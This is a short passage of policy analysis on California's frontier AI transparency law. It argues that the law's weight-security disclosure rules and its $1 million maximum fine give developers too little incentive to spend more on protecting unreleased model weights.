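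California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to do what they have published. The law therefore covers the months when a theft would give away the most, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would do little to persuade the developer in the example to spend another $20 million a year mostly for other people's benefit.
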